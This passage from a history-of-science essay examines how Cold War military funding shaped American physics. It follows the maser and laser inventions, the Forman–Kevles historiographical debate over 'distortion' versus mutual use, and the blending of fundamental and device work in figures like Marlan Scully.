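On the morning of April 26, 1951, before a committee meeting in Washington, Townes sat on a park bench and worked out how to produce the waves without the tubes. Molecules could produce them if he separated the excited ones from the rest and put them in a resonant cavity. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound at Harvard had already produced a population inversion in a crystal, for reasons unrelated to building a device. Townes, who knew about feedback from radar work, thought of using the cavity to make each bit of radiation stimulate more. He considered the idea too speculative to mention at the meeting.

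Joseph Weber, a former Navy engineer studying for a doctorate at Catholic University, independently thought of amplifying microwaves by stimulated emission. His design had no cavity to send the waves back through the molecules, and he dropped it when he calculated that the effect would be tiny.

Back at Columbia, Townes gave the problem to a postdoctoral fellow, Herbert Zeiger, and a graduate student, James Gordon. They planned to send a beam of ammonia through an uneven electric field, which would deflect the lower-level molecules and let the excited ones through to the cavity. Townes first wanted to use ammonia containing heavy hydrogen, which emits at about half a millimeter, close to the wavelength the Navy's committee wanted. But the group calculated that a cavity for such short waves would hold energy badly, so Townes switched to ordinary ammonia. It emits at 1.25 centimeters, a wavelength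 for which he could buy good detectors and waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves.

He could also buy good generators for that wavelength, so the switch meant temporarily giving up on what the committee wanted. The radar equipment already available influenced the design more than the military's stated need did. In 1953 the group set a more modest aim, a spectrometer and amplifier, so that Gordon could still earn his doctorate if the device never generated waves of its own.

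After nearly two years, Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the department's senior physicists, came to Townes's laboratory and told him to stop. He later recalled them saying that the maser would not work and that he was wasting the department's money. Townes had tenure and carried on. Gordon got the apparatus to amplify at the end of 1953 and to generate its own waves in April 1954, with an output of about a hundredth of a microwatt.

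This episode supports the physicists who said they were free. Two colleagues pressed Townes to quit for reasons that were not military, and the services' money let him continue against their advice. If the contract had specified one device, an officer might well have canceled the project when it gave up its original wavelength. But the services' general support for the laboratory also reflected their view that it was worth keeping physicists with these skills working on microwaves, whatever they built.

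The new device was immediately useful in physics. Its output had a very pure frequency, and Gordon, Zeiger and Townes used it to measure fine details of ammonia's spectrum. The device did not give the Navy a millimeter-wave transmitter.

### Basov and Prokhorov in Moscow

At a meeting of the Faraday Society in England in spring 1955, Alexander Prokhorov of the Lebedev Institute in Moscow presented a theory of what he called a molecular generator. Townes, who was in the audience, had not known of the Soviet project. He stood up and said that he had such a device working. Prokhorov, his colleague Nikolai Basov, and Townes shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in physics.

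The Soviet physicists had military support, so they are not a good test of whether the maser needed it. Prokhorov returned from the infantry to the institute in 1944 to study how to keep radio-wave generators at a steady frequency, a problem that mattered for radar. From 1948 he studied whether electrons circling in a particle accelerator could be a source of microwaves. The authorities kept this work secret because the accelerator belonged to the atomic bomb program, and Prokhorov published it only in 1956, once it was clear that the method was too weak to be practical.

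In the early 1950s he took up microwave spectroscopy at the suggestion of Sergei Vavilov, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The field was flourishing in America but hardly existed in the Soviet Union, and Stalin had told scientists to overtake foreign science. According to laboratory reports that da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found, about a third of the laboratory's research from 1952 was classified. The government had ordered the laboratory to measure the magnetic properties of atomic nuclei. These measurements could help nuclear theorists and so were distantly connected to the bomb.

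Basov and Prokhorov set out to build a better spectrometer. In a gas, molecules move toward and away from the incoming wave, which spreads out the frequencies they absorb. To reduce this effect, they planned to use a beam of molecules moving in one direction, as physicists at Princeton had proposed, and to sort the molecules with an electric field. In January 1953, at a classified conference, Basov and Prokhorov pointed out that a beam of only excited molecules would emit radiation when a wave passed through. By the end of that year they had realized that such a beam could generate waves on its own, and in January 1954 they sent the idea to a journal. They learned of Townes's project in the second half of 1954.

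The Columbia group had started with a generator and retreated to a spectrometer, while the Moscow group had moved in the opposite direction. The two groups also understood the device differently. Prokhorov belonged to a school of physicists who had used nonlinear equations since before the war to study oscillating systems, from clocks to radio tubes. He saw the maser as another system that turned a steady supply of energy into a regular oscillation.

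The difference affected their results. Gordon, Zeiger and Townes assumed that the width of their maser's spectral line depended on how long a molecule took to cross the cavity, and estimated 4 kilohertz. They measured 6 to 8 kilohertz. Basov calculated 7 kilohertz by accounting for saturation, in which a molecule in a strong field gives up its energy before it reaches the far end of the cavity, broadening the line. But the Soviet physicists were behind in hardware. Their microwave source was weaker, and they calculated that a generator using cesium fluoride and the usual molecular beam would need a better cavity than anyone could make.

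Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov call the Soviet path theory-driven and the American path gadget-driven. This partly supports Forman, because surplus radar equipment let the Americans succeed by adjusting an apparatus before they had a full theory of it. But military patronage alone cannot explain the difference in style, since both groups had military connections. The Soviet style also had older causes, as Prokhorov's teachers were already combining advanced theory with practical devices in the 1930s, with support from a state that valued radio. Physics could therefore develop an emphasis on devices before the Cold War.

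The Soviet work was not fully independent either. Basov and Prokhorov built on American papers and entered a field that the American radar program had helped to create. Their success makes it likely that someone would have invented the maser soon even if Townes had dropped the project, as his colleagues urged. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would have done so without radar research.

### Solid-state masers and quiet receivers

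The ammonia maser amplified only a narrow band of frequencies, and its beam contained few molecules. In 1956 Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard worked out a way to use a solid instead. Certain ions in a crystal, such as chromium in ruby, have several closely spaced energy levels when the crystal is in a magnetic field. Bloembergen's scheme used three of these levels. A strong microwave "pump" drives ions between level 1, the lowest, and level 3, the highest, until the two hold equal numbers. Level 2 will normally hold either more ions than each of them, which creates an inversion between 2 and 1, or fewer, which creates one between 3 and 2. The pump can run continuously, and the operator can tune the maser by changing the magnetic field.

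The advantage for radar was low noise. Every receiver adds random signals that can drown out a faint echo. A maser cooled with liquid helium adds very little noise, so the operator can detect weaker signals. Radio astronomers and satellite communications engineers were interested in masers for the same reason.

The military's influence is easy to see in the engineering that followed. At Hughes Aircraft, a defense contractor in California, Theodore Maiman designed an unusually light and compact ruby maser for the Army Signal Corps, since weight matters much more to an army than in a laboratory. Even so, the maser never became a common military receiver, because other amplifiers, though noisier, were sturdier and needed no liquid helium. One scientist quoted in Invention & Technology judged that the maser's most important application may have been to spur engineers to invent these more convenient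 amplifiers.

### From microwaves to light

According to Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988), a staff member of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research visited the Columbia Radiation Laboratory early in 1957 and suggested that Townes and other senior physicists try to extend the maser to millimeter, submillimeter and even infrared waves. Most physicists expected this to be difficult. Spontaneous emission increases steeply with frequency, so atoms would tend to leave the upper level before anyone could use them, and the power required might become impossible to supply. Nobody could build a cavity as small as the waves.

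Townes worked through the problem that September. He found that he needed no more excited atoms for visible light than for longer waves, and that experimental methods for visible light were already well developed, so he could skip the millimeter region. He also decided to use a cavity much larger than the wavelength. In October he took the problem to Arthur Schawlow, his brother-in-law, at Bell Laboratories, where Townes was a consultant. Schawlow proposed a long tube with a mirror at each end and transparent sides. Waves traveling along the axis would bounce between the mirrors and grow, and all others would escape.

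Their paper, "Infrared and Optical Masers", appeared in the *Physical Review* in December 1958, after Bell's parent company, AT&T, had applied for a patent. In July Townes had asked the Air Force office for money to build a potassium-vapor laser, listing high-resolution spectroscopy and length measurement among its uses. The office approved the request by September, and one of its scientists thought it might have been the quickest contract the office ever issued.

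The Air Force had asked for shorter waves and was eager to pay, but it was Townes's equations that led him to jump to visible light. Bell was interested in communications. Townes's students tried to build a laser with potassium vapor, but the vapor darkened the glass tube and damaged its seals, and they were still struggling with it when other laboratories built the first lasers.

### Gould, TRG and the Pentagon's million dollars

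Townes had also talked in October 1957 with Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student who was exciting thallium vapor with light for his thesis. Gould had been thinking along similar lines, and he was alarmed. By November 13 he had written out a design with mirrors at both ends of a tube and had a notary stamp it. He headed it "LASER", for "light amplification by stimulated emission of radiation", and listed uses including spectrometry, radar, communication, and heating a small target until nuclei fused.

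Gould left Columbia in 1958 without his degree and joined Technical Research Group (TRG), a company of about a hundred people that got most of its income from military contracts. TRG asked ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency, for $300,000 to try his ideas one at a time, and in 1959 ARPA gave it $999,000 to try them all at once.

According to Optica, the optics society, ARPA's reviewers thought lasers had good prospects for communications, for marking targets and for finding their range. ARPA was also looking for ways to stop ballistic missiles and was interested in beam weapons. Hecht writes in *The First Time the Laser Was Classified* that Gould's proposal did not mention laser weapons, but according to the Optica history, Gould suggested that lasers might eventually be powerful enough to destroy targets. Gould had thought of the device and its uses, and TRG had sought a sponsor, before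 ARPA changed the scale of the work and made it secret.

The secrecy hurt the project because Gould could not take full part in research based on his own ideas. The Pentagon had refused him a security clearance because he had belonged to a Marxist study group during the war. Hecht traces the classification to an argument between Bell Laboratories and ARPA in 1959, and says that it delayed the laser work of both. Bell's managers feared that the Pentagon might classify all laser research, so they encouraged their physicist Ali Javan to publish early and present his work at a conference that June.

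### Maiman's ruby

The Navy's quantum electronics conference of September 1959 was mainly about microwaves, and only two speakers discussed lasers. One was Schawlow, who dismissed pink ruby as a laser material. Its red light came from ions falling to their lowest level, where nearly all of them start, so an experimenter would have to excite more than half of them. Measurements by Irwin Wieder at Westinghouse also suggested that ruby turned only about 1 percent of the absorbed light into useful excitation.

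Maiman, who was at the conference to talk about masers, doubted Wieder's figure. He preferred solids to gases because they could give more power in a smaller, more rugged device, and he knew ruby from his maser work. Back at Hughes he found that the efficiency was close to 100 percent. But even the brightest arc lamp could barely have kept a ruby laser running continuously, so he settled for pulses and put a small ruby rod with silvered ends inside the coil of a photographer's flashlamp. On May 16, 1960, when he and his assistant Irnee D'Haenens raised the lamp above 950 volts, the red pulses suddenly grew much brighter.

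Hughes paid for this from company funds, and Maiman's supervisor had doubted that ruby would work. But Hughes sold mainly to the armed services, and defense firms often paid for early research themselves so that they could own the inventions and later sell them to a program office. Maiman also wanted a powerful, rugged laser, which suited military customers. So the research was not independent of the military, even though the company paid for it and no officer had asked for a ruby laser. The first physics journal Maiman approached rejected his paper, and Hughes announced the result at a press conference in July.

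Teams at company laboratories had made five kinds of laser by the end of 1960. One was Maiman's ruby laser. Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson at IBM built two more from doped crystals of calcium fluoride. Schawlow and George Devlin at Bell and a pair at Varian Associates used dark ruby, and Javan, William Bennett and Donald Herriott at Bell made the first continuous laser, from helium and neon. TRG, with its ARPA contract, copied Maiman's laser from press reports within three weeks and operated a cesium-vapor laser of its own in 1962.

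### The services take over

After 1960 the military services stopped waiting for physicists to propose research. According to Physics Today, the head of the Army Ordnance Missile Command wrote in 1962 that the laser might be the biggest breakthrough in weapons since the atomic bomb. The Defense Department's spending on laser research outside its own laboratories rose from about $1.5 million in 1960 to about $20 million in fiscal year 1963.

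Some of the money went to weapons projects with definite goals. The Army spent $8.8 million on high-energy lasers between 1962 and 1968, roughly half of it in its own laboratories. It chose glass containing neodymium because manufacturers could cast it in large pieces and because its infrared beam was invisible to an enemy but detectable by the Army's sensors. In 1962, Project Seaside, run by ARPA and the Navy, aimed to build a high-power prototype within eighteen months. None of these efforts produced a practical beam weapon. Lasers worked well in more modest uses, including rangefinders and the guided bombs that American aircraft dropped in Vietnam.

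The Army also gave 23 universities $2,720,500 for optical equipment, about $118,000 each on average, to "stimulate defense oriented research in modern optics" and to relieve a shortage of trained people. This is the best evidence in the laser's history for Forman's claim about problem choice, because a military office picked a field, said why, and paid universities to expand it. But the grants came after the laser's invention, when lasers were already attracting physicists everywhere. Some of them would surely have bought lasers with other money, though nobody has shown how many.

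### "Gadget" or common interest

Forman returned to the maser in a 1996 essay, *Into quantum electronics*, subtitled "The maser as 'gadget' of Cold-War America". As da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov summarize his view, the habits and equipment of wartime projects steered physicists toward "gadgeteering", or developing devices such as atomic clocks, masers and lasers. A physicist like Townes could believe in pure science while his open research was the visible part of a larger defense effort that used the same laboratory and apparatus.

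Bromberg starts with the different reasons people wanted a laser. Spectroscopists wanted an instrument, telephone engineers a new channel, and the Pentagon a possible weapon. Building one also raised good physics problems, such as how helium atoms pass their energy to neon. She also denies that academic, industrial and military scientists were separate groups. Professors sat on Defense Department committees, companies recruited physicists by offering them freedom, and program officers were often loyal to their own scientific fields. Townes left Columbia in 1959 to direct research at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised ARPA. On her account, these inventors saw a device's scientific, commercial and military uses together, so there was no pure research for the military to divert.

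Forman and Bromberg disagree less about what happened than about how to interpret it. Forman can accept every link that Bromberg describes and reply that this is how patronage worked, since an officer need not give orders if physicists have already learned to find his problems interesting. Bromberg's evidence is strong against a cruder version of Forman's thesis, in which the military set the problems and physicists solved them, because Townes abandoned the Navy's wavelength and the first laser came from a material that the experts had rejected. The evidence is weaker against the claim that fifteen years of radar work had changed what physicists were good at and what they found worth doing. Townes and Weber both had a background in military electronics, and Prokhorov had worked on generators that radar needed.

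There is little evidence about what physicists gave up to work on masers and lasers. The clearest example comes from IBM, where Sorokin and Stevenson returned from the Navy's conference in 1959 and, as Sorokin recalled, decided to "drop what we were doing" and work on lasers. IBM wanted to make a name for its new laboratory and expected light to be useful in its machines.

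## Kevles's reply: physicists and the military used each other

Daniel Kevles, a Caltech historian who had written *The Physicists*, a well-known history of the American physics profession, answered Forman in 1990. He accepted most of Forman's facts. Both historians gave defense agencies a central role, and both wrote about the Korean War's effect on federal support for science. They disagreed about whether military funding had harmed physics and about who had taken advantage of whom.

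### The argument of "Cold War and Hot Physics"

Kevles began with the Second World War, when physicists contributed so much to the Allied victory that the government came to see large public investment in research and training as necessary for national security. By the late 1940s, Kevles wrote, Washington was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through the Department of Defense and the AEC. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, raised this spending permanently. Defense agencies were the main patrons of the country's civilian science from 1945 to 1957. So far this is close to Forman's premise about money, though Kevles gave training as much weight as research.

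Kevles gives physicists a more active role than Forman, who portrays them as taking military money and misunderstanding what it was doing to them. In Kevles's account, they helped the government decide what to build. They became deeply involved in advising it on national security technologies, and in 1951 a new Science Advisory Committee gave them access to the White House, which they used to help speed up the missile program.

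Kevles then argued that physics flourished under this patronage, both in high-energy particle physics, which offered the military very little it could use, and in fields directly related to national security, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics (the making of very small electronic components). He concluded that physics had become more diverse and had joined the national security research network "across a broad front."

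Particle physics is Kevles's best evidence against Forman. If military money pushed physicists toward devices, it is odd that the same money built the most expensive instruments ever made for a subject that wasn't expected to produce devices. AEC officials said they paid for accelerators to keep a reserve of nuclear physicists and to beat the Soviet Union, but those motives had little effect on which particles physicists looked for.

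Even if work on both fundamental questions and devices grew, Forman could still be right, because his claim can be about shares. Suppose that before the war physicists divided their effort equally between the two, and that funding then grew 25-fold, Forman's figure for basic research, while the fundamental share fell from a half to a fifth. Spending on fundamental questions would still have risen tenfold. That budget would fit both Kevles's account of flourishing and Forman's account of a turn toward devices. Nobody has established the real shares, so this example shows only that the two accounts are compatible.

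Forman could also accept Kevles's conclusion about integration almost word for word, but he saw integration as the harm, while Kevles saw it as how a larger and more varied physics came to exist. This integration extended well beyond universities. In the 1950s the Defense Department paid for a third of all research and development in American industry, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, so a physicist who left a university for a company often kept the same funder.

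### Whether physics has a proper course

Kevles also objected to the word "distortion", because it presupposes that physics had a proper course, which physicists would have followed if the military had left them alone. He saw no reason to believe this. In his view, physicists have always worked on what their training, instruments and patrons made possible, and historians have no privileged version of physics to compare with the one that developed.

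The history of American physics before 1940 supports Kevles. In 1883 the physicist Henry Rowland told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that he was tired of seeing professors "degrading their chairs by the pursuit of applied science". Weisel quotes the speech as an early statement of the ideal of pure science, but Rowland was also complaining that American physicists were not living up to that ideal, sixty years before the Navy had money to offer them. Half a century after the speech, medical donors helped fund Lawrence's cyclotrons.

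The civilian patron that physicists might have had after the war would also have had aims. Kevles writes in *Changed Partnership* that under Senator Kilgore's legislation, the government would have planned federal research around liberal social purposes, such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside. Kilgore also wanted to distribute at least part of the money in every field geographically and to support the social sciences. A physics department funded this way would also have had reasons to adjust its plans. Bush and most of the country's leading scientists opposed Kilgore.

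These examples count heavily against the version of Forman's thesis in which the military corrupted a pure physics. They count much less against a plainer version, in which the money changed what physicists did. When ONR moved its low-temperature program into solid-state physics, it gave physicists a reason to work on cold solids. A historian can say so without claiming that they ought to have been working on something else. The plainer version still needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to supply, but that difficulty is common to causal claims in history.

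Part of the dispute is therefore about blame. "Distortion" is an accusation, and so is Forman's remark that society had used its physicists. The essay in Berfrois observes that American scholars still readily ask who signed a Faustian bargain, most of all in the history of science. In *The Human Sciences in Cold War America* (2007), the historian Joel Isaac complained of moralistic and sometimes tendentious claims about the state and the universities in the literature on subjects such as psychology and economics. He recommended connecting postwar trends to those of the 1920s and 1930s, so that historians would attribute less to the Cold War. For physics, that would mean paying more attention to cases like Kemble's wartime plans for the Harvard department.

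Kevles's reply would also lose something without the accusation, because "mutual use" is a judgment too. It implies that the exchange was roughly fair.

### What each side wanted

The armed services wanted to keep working together after the war at least as much as the physicists did. In April 1944, the War and Navy Departments invited Bush to meet with forty senior officers to discuss how to keep the country's top scientists working with the military after the war. The departments could not compel professors to stay once the wartime research office closed.

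In *Science and the Navy*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky attributes the Navy's generosity toward basic research largely to a bureaucratic accident rather than to any particularly enlightened policy. He describes ONR as a "surrogate national science foundation" between 1946 and 1950. The office then had to defend itself against a Navy that doubted the value of independent scientific advice, so it developed a national-security argument for basic research. Sapolsky credits that argument with giving American science its golden age.

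This supports Kevles in one way. ONR's program officers were civilian scientists and reserve officers who liked research and, much like the physicists, used the Navy's budget to get more of it. An officer who fought his admirals to keep funding a spectroscopist was hardly imposing their wishes on spectroscopy. According to Physics Today, half of ONR's research and development money went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities.

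By Sapolsky's dates, ONR acted as a surrogate foundation for four years, while Kevles's article covers more than ten, which limits how far Kevles can generalize from the Navy. The rest of the Navy eventually wore away ONR's independence through bureaucratic struggles. Physicists who got used to open-ended support in 1948 had built laboratories and taken on students that they still had to pay for when the terms tightened.

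The AEC also offered money before anyone asked for it. Strauss, its chairman, took Lyman Spitzer and other fusion researchers aside and asked questions such as "How much money can you use?" Spitzer, the astrophysicist who led Princeton's secret fusion project, later recalled being surprised and a little worried. Strauss wanted a working reactor before the Soviets or the British had one. The researchers wanted that too, but their machines kept failing because plasmas were unstable in ways nobody had known about. Weisel counts the discovery of these instabilities among the most important results of the program's secret years. The AEC did not get the power source it had paid for, but the program produced a new branch of theory, which gave the physicists a good subject to study.

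Physicists could also push a patron into changing its rules, though they needed allies in Congress and industry. In 1957 Clifford Furnas, the chancellor of the University of Buffalo, told a congressional committee that "basic scientific information should hardly ever be classified", and that fusion was research into general laws of nature. Representative Clare Hoffman replied that releasing basic science might help an enemy in wartime. In September 1958, after two years of pressure from scientists, industry and members of Congress, the AEC presented its fusion work at an international conference in Geneva. The work had been secret for seven years.

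Physicists also justified work they already wanted to do in terms a patron would accept. Kemble had done this with Harvard's president, and Lawrence with his medical donors. Often, though, officials supplied such justifications themselves, as when Eisenhower's adviser recommended Stanford's two-mile accelerator partly for national prestige, or when Piore defended projects of no visible use to the Navy as "listening posts".

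On Kevles's reading, physicists chose their problems first and added the military justification in such documents afterward, so the justification cannot have shaped the work. That seems right for the Stanford accelerator, whose design did not depend on the prestige argument. It is less convincing for smaller projects. A physicist who writes in a proposal that his crystal might make a better amplifier then has a reason to find out whether it does, and the sponsor's representatives may ask about the amplifier on their next visit. To learn whether this happened, a historian would have to compare the proposal with the papers the group later published.

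### Physicists as advisers

The strongest evidence for mutual use in Kevles's account is scientists' influence on the government. During the early Cold War, they often exercised it through summer studies, in which a group of scientists spent a few months on one military problem. Project Charles, a 1951 study of air defense at MIT, helped make the case for Lincoln Laboratory. According to Physics Today's *Scientists, Security, and Lessons from the Cold War*, these studies flourished while their leaders had the attention of the president and other decision makers.

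President Truman created the Science Advisory Committee in April 1951, during the Korean War, as part of the Office of Defense Mobilization. DuBridge, who worried in public about what military money might do to basic science, became its chairman the next year. In 1954 the committee met President Eisenhower, who asked for a study of the danger of surprise attack. MIT's president, James Killian, led the study panel, which recommended giving the highest priority to an intercontinental ballistic missile, and Eisenhower did so in 1955. After Sputnik he moved the committee into the White House.

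The scientists proposed weapons that some officers had been slow to develop, and they won, so they don't look like victims of the military. Some physicists offered ideas even after renouncing weapons work. Robert Wilson had cut all his ties with making atomic weapons when he left Los Alamos. Yet in 1950, as head of Cornell's nuclear physics laboratory, he designed a mobile electron gun meant to destroy atomic bombs. He came up with the idea himself, without a sponsor's direction, using what he knew about accelerators.

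The advisers could reliably get more of what the government already wanted, but they had less power when they disagreed with it. In October 1949 the AEC's General Advisory Committee, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out program to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the government to go ahead three months later, and in 1954 the AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition. The committee had also been overruled on a smaller question in 1948, when it argued that one large accelerator was enough and the AEC built two.

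According to Physics Today, their influence faded in the 1960s because politicians became less willing to accept technical limits on policy, and because the services and defense agencies built up their own experts, who could plan large projects without outside help. In 1960 the Defense Department began to fund JASON, a select group of scientists who still spend their summers on its technical problems with unusual independence. But JASON has not matched the scope and impact of the 1950s summer studies.

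Physicists influenced weapons policy through the advisory system. This is only indirect evidence about the content of physics, because a scientist could be very influential in Washington while his own department shifted toward the Navy's problems. Most physicists never advised the government. A postdoctoral fellow on a Navy contract could not use the state as DuBridge or Killian could, but the phrase "physicists and the military used each other" groups him with them.

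Forman's argument might even be stronger because the advisers were so active. A physicist who spent his summers on air defense and the rest of the year teaching brought the military's problems to campus without an officer having to send them. Kevles can reply, without contradicting this, that such a physicist went to Washington because he thought the Soviet threat was real, and that citizens are entitled to think so.

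### Geiger and Schweber

Roger Geiger made a similar case about universities in his study of academic research between 1945 and 1970. He argued that Forman and Leslie had oversimplified the relationship by describing the military as dragging scientists away from basic science and toward applications. For the early part of the period, he wrote, "the interests of patrons and those of scientists largely coincided". Weisel, who quotes this, adds that defense agencies readily paid for basic work at universities until money ran short in the late 1960s. The scientists who held the contracts often considered the work fundamental.

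If the interests of physicists and the military coincided until the late 1960s and then diverged, they were separate interests that overlapped because of circumstances, as mutual use requires. In that case, physicists had also come to depend on that overlap.

Silvan Schweber, a physicist who became a historian, wrote about ONR in a 1988 chapter called "The mutual embrace of science and the military". The title attributes initiative to both sides, as Kevles did two years later. But Schweber was also a close friend of Forman, and he later explained how Forman's writings, including those on postwar physics, had influenced his own biography of the theorist Hans Bethe. His example suggests that historians do not have to choose a side as firmly as the debate makes it appear, since the embrace could be mutual and still change the physicists.

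Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, noted that earlier accounts often told the story of Cold War science as a modern version of Faust. Newer work, they wrote, shows that the source and scale of funding did not determine the outcomes of research, which sometimes ran against the patron's interests. In one of their examples, a military-funded project at Harvard's Russian Research Center interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was less monolithic, more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Another example is game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Scholars developed its tools to study war, and others later made them vital to peace studies and used them in evolutionary biology.

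These cases show that military sponsors did not dictate the researchers' conclusions, but Forman never claimed they did. The refugee project fits his thesis rather well, because its scholars reached an unwelcome conclusion about the question their sponsor cared about, how strong the Soviet system was. Game theory is better evidence for Kevles, because its later users applied it to questions that did not interest the military. Heyck and Kaiser also stress how much relations between scientists and the state varied among agencies and individuals. If they are right, "physics under military patronage" may be too broad a subject for either Forman or Kevles to be simply correct.

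### Where the interests came from

Forman has an answer to Geiger and Kevles that does not require evidence that officers gave physicists orders. Even if physicists and their patrons wanted the same things in 1955, the physicists may have wanted them because of ten years of nearly universal defense funding.

This could have happened without anyone changing his mind. ONR had to turn down most of the worthwhile proposals it received. If its officers tended to choose those closer to the Navy's interests, the physicists who won contracts would already have shared those interests more than physicists in general did, and they would truthfully have reported that the Navy let them do what they wanted. The others would have had smaller laboratories and fewer students, so within a decade a larger share of the profession would have been trained by physicists the Navy had funded. The satisfaction of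 Geiger's contract holders is therefore weak evidence about what the whole profession would have chosen.

Money can also create an interest where there was none. In a 2015 article described in Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the field of nonlinear optics grew out of the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down enemy missiles with lasers. Nonlinear optics is the study of how very intense light alters the material it passes through, which can make red light come out partly as ultraviolet. Its founders did secret work for military contractors and open work at elite universities, and learned to combine the two smoothly. From their published papers, they appeared to be following their curiosity, and they probably were, but missile defense had helped to make them curious. Other physicists would very likely have studied these effects eventually, since lasers produce them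 for anyone who looks, but perhaps in smaller numbers and with less urgency.

Military funding could also have redirected physicists who were willing to take it. A physicist who gladly accepts a better-funded problem has still left the old one, even if he never regrets it. If both sides got what they wanted, "mutual use" is a fair description of the bargain, but the physics may still have changed.

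Kevles has a good reply to part of this. If physicists who resisted the military are evidence of its pressure, and physicists who welcomed it are evidence that it had captured their minds, then no behavior could count against Forman's thesis. The same argument would also apply to any patron, since all patrons shape the interests of the people they support. The Rockefeller Foundation shaped Lawrence's interests, but nobody would say that his interest in treating cancer was therefore false.

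So the argument about formed interests needs evidence of what physicists wanted before the money arrived, or of how their interests changed as funding rose and fell. Weisel's plasma physicists offer some evidence for it, because their view of which plasmas were worth studying changed with the fusion budget. The Harvard physicists offer some evidence for Kevles, because they made their postwar plans before the postwar agencies existed, although by 1944 they had spent several years on war work.

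Townes belongs somewhere between them. He had his own scientific reason for wanting shorter waves when the Navy asked him about them, but he had come to microwaves through wartime radar.

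## Fundamental and applied work in the same hands

Forman's claim that physics moved toward devices depends on being able to tell device work from fundamental physics. Kevles relies on the same distinction when he cites particle physics as a subject that flourished although the military could hardly use it. It is easy to tell a radar tube from an experiment on new particles, but the distinction is much harder to make in quantum electronics, the source of Forman's main examples, because the same people often did both kinds of work and used what they learned from one in the other.

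### Marlan Scully

In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), Joan Bromberg agreed that American physicists had close ties to the military. But she argued that people who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental problems at the same time, some in the foundations of quantum theory. Her evidence came from the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the study of light's quantum behavior. Her main example was the theorist Marlan Scully, whose applied and basic research, she argued, stimulated each other.

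In an AIP interview, *Marlan Scully* (2021), Scully described the thesis on the photon nature of laser light that he wrote at Yale in the mid-1960s under the Nobel laureate Willis Lamb. Well above threshold, a laser produces a steady wave much like a radio signal. Well below threshold, its light fluctuates irregularly, like a lamp's. Roy Glauber at Harvard had shown how quantum theory could describe a steady wave in terms of photons, but not how a laser gets from one condition to the other. Lamb told Scully he wouldn't be able to solve this problem, but helped him solve it after returning from a summer away.

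An engineer could build a laser without the answer, and Scully himself called the question somewhat philosophical. But while working with Lamb he also learned about laser gyroscopes, in which two beams travel in opposite directions around a ring. When the ring turns, the beams' frequencies differ slightly, and navigators use the difference to measure how fast an aircraft or missile is turning. Atoms emit some photons at random, which blurs each beam's frequency and limits how slow a rotation the gyroscope can detect. A theory of the fluctuations in laser light is therefore useful to gyroscope builders, and Scully later consulted on gyroscopes for Litton Industries.

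Around 1970 Scully moved to the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center. Its founder, the astronomer Aden Meinel, had agreed to work on optics for satellites if the Air Force built him the center. When Scully described his physics, Meinel replied that it was important "too", and Scully learned he was also expected to bring in money. He got it from the Air Force's laboratory at Kirtland, from Los Alamos and from nearly every civilian agency. In the 1980s he consulted for the Air Force on using lasers against missiles, because he thought stopping missiles before they reached cities would be a wonderful accomplishment.

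AIP's *Oral history interview with Marlan O. Scully* (2004), a catalogue entry for Bromberg's interviews with him, lists this defense work alongside his "quantum eraser". A particle that can take two paths produces an interference pattern, which disappears if anything records which path the particle took. Scully proposed that erasing the record could bring the pattern back. The idea concerns what a measurement is, but the entry also mentions its application to new devices.

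Scully later took an idea about quantum coherence from theory to devices in the same way. Around 1990 he and several other physicists realized that atoms in a suitable mixture of quantum states have two ways of absorbing light that cancel each other, so a laser could work without a population inversion. By his account, two laboratories failed to build one before he and Edward Fry succeeded at Texas A&M University. After the anthrax letters of 2001, DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave him a million dollars to find out why his method of detecting anthrax with the same kind of coherence wouldn't work. He then used the method to detect anthrax.

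Scully is a strong counterexample to the idea that military work drew physicists away from fundamental questions, since he kept returning to them for decades while defense agencies funded some of his work. But his recollections also partly support Forman. As a graduate student he found general relativity fascinating, but given his philosophy of "applied physics first", he considered it "no place to spend your time". He took up a foundational problem about lasers instead. Devices, and the jobs that came with them, had affected which fundamental questions he thought worth pursuing. He came back to relativity later, when he worked on black holes.

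When an interviewer asked Scully about the balance of basic and applied research at Arizona, he answered "50/50". His examples came from his work during the pandemic, on black holes and virus detection, so the answer is better evidence of how he thinks about physics than of how researchers at the center spent their time in the 1970s.

### Consultants and nonlinear optics

Scully moved between fundamental and applied problems during his career. Benjamin Wilson's 2015 article "The Consultants" is about nonlinear optics, a whole specialty that formed through the same kind of movement.

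Some of the physics of nonlinear optics is older than the laser. According to Hecht's *Lasers and the Growth of Nonlinear Optics*, Sergei Vavilov, who later steered Prokhorov toward microwave spectroscopy, observed with a colleague in 1926 that very bright flashes can saturate a material so that it absorbs less light. During the Second World War, the American Brian O'Brien used saturation in an instrument for spotting Japanese bombers that attacked with the sun behind them.

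Light passing through a material pushes its charges back and forth. The resulting polarization P depends on the electric field E of the light:

P = ε₀(χ₁E + χ₂E² + χ₃E³ + …),

where ε₀ is a constant and the χ's measure how the material responds. In ordinary light only the first term matters. In an intense beam the others begin to count. If E varies as cos ωt, the second term varies as cos² ωt, which equals ½(1 + cos 2ωt), so the charges also radiate at twice the original frequency. The third term makes the speed of light in the material depend on the beam's intensity, and a powerful beam can then focus itself or break up.

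Peter Franken of the University of Michigan thought of trying to double the frequency of laser light while sitting through talks on lasers in March 1961, and his group soon did it. Scully recalled that Lamb had told Franken it wouldn't work, because the photons in a laser beam were too thinly spread for two to arrive together.

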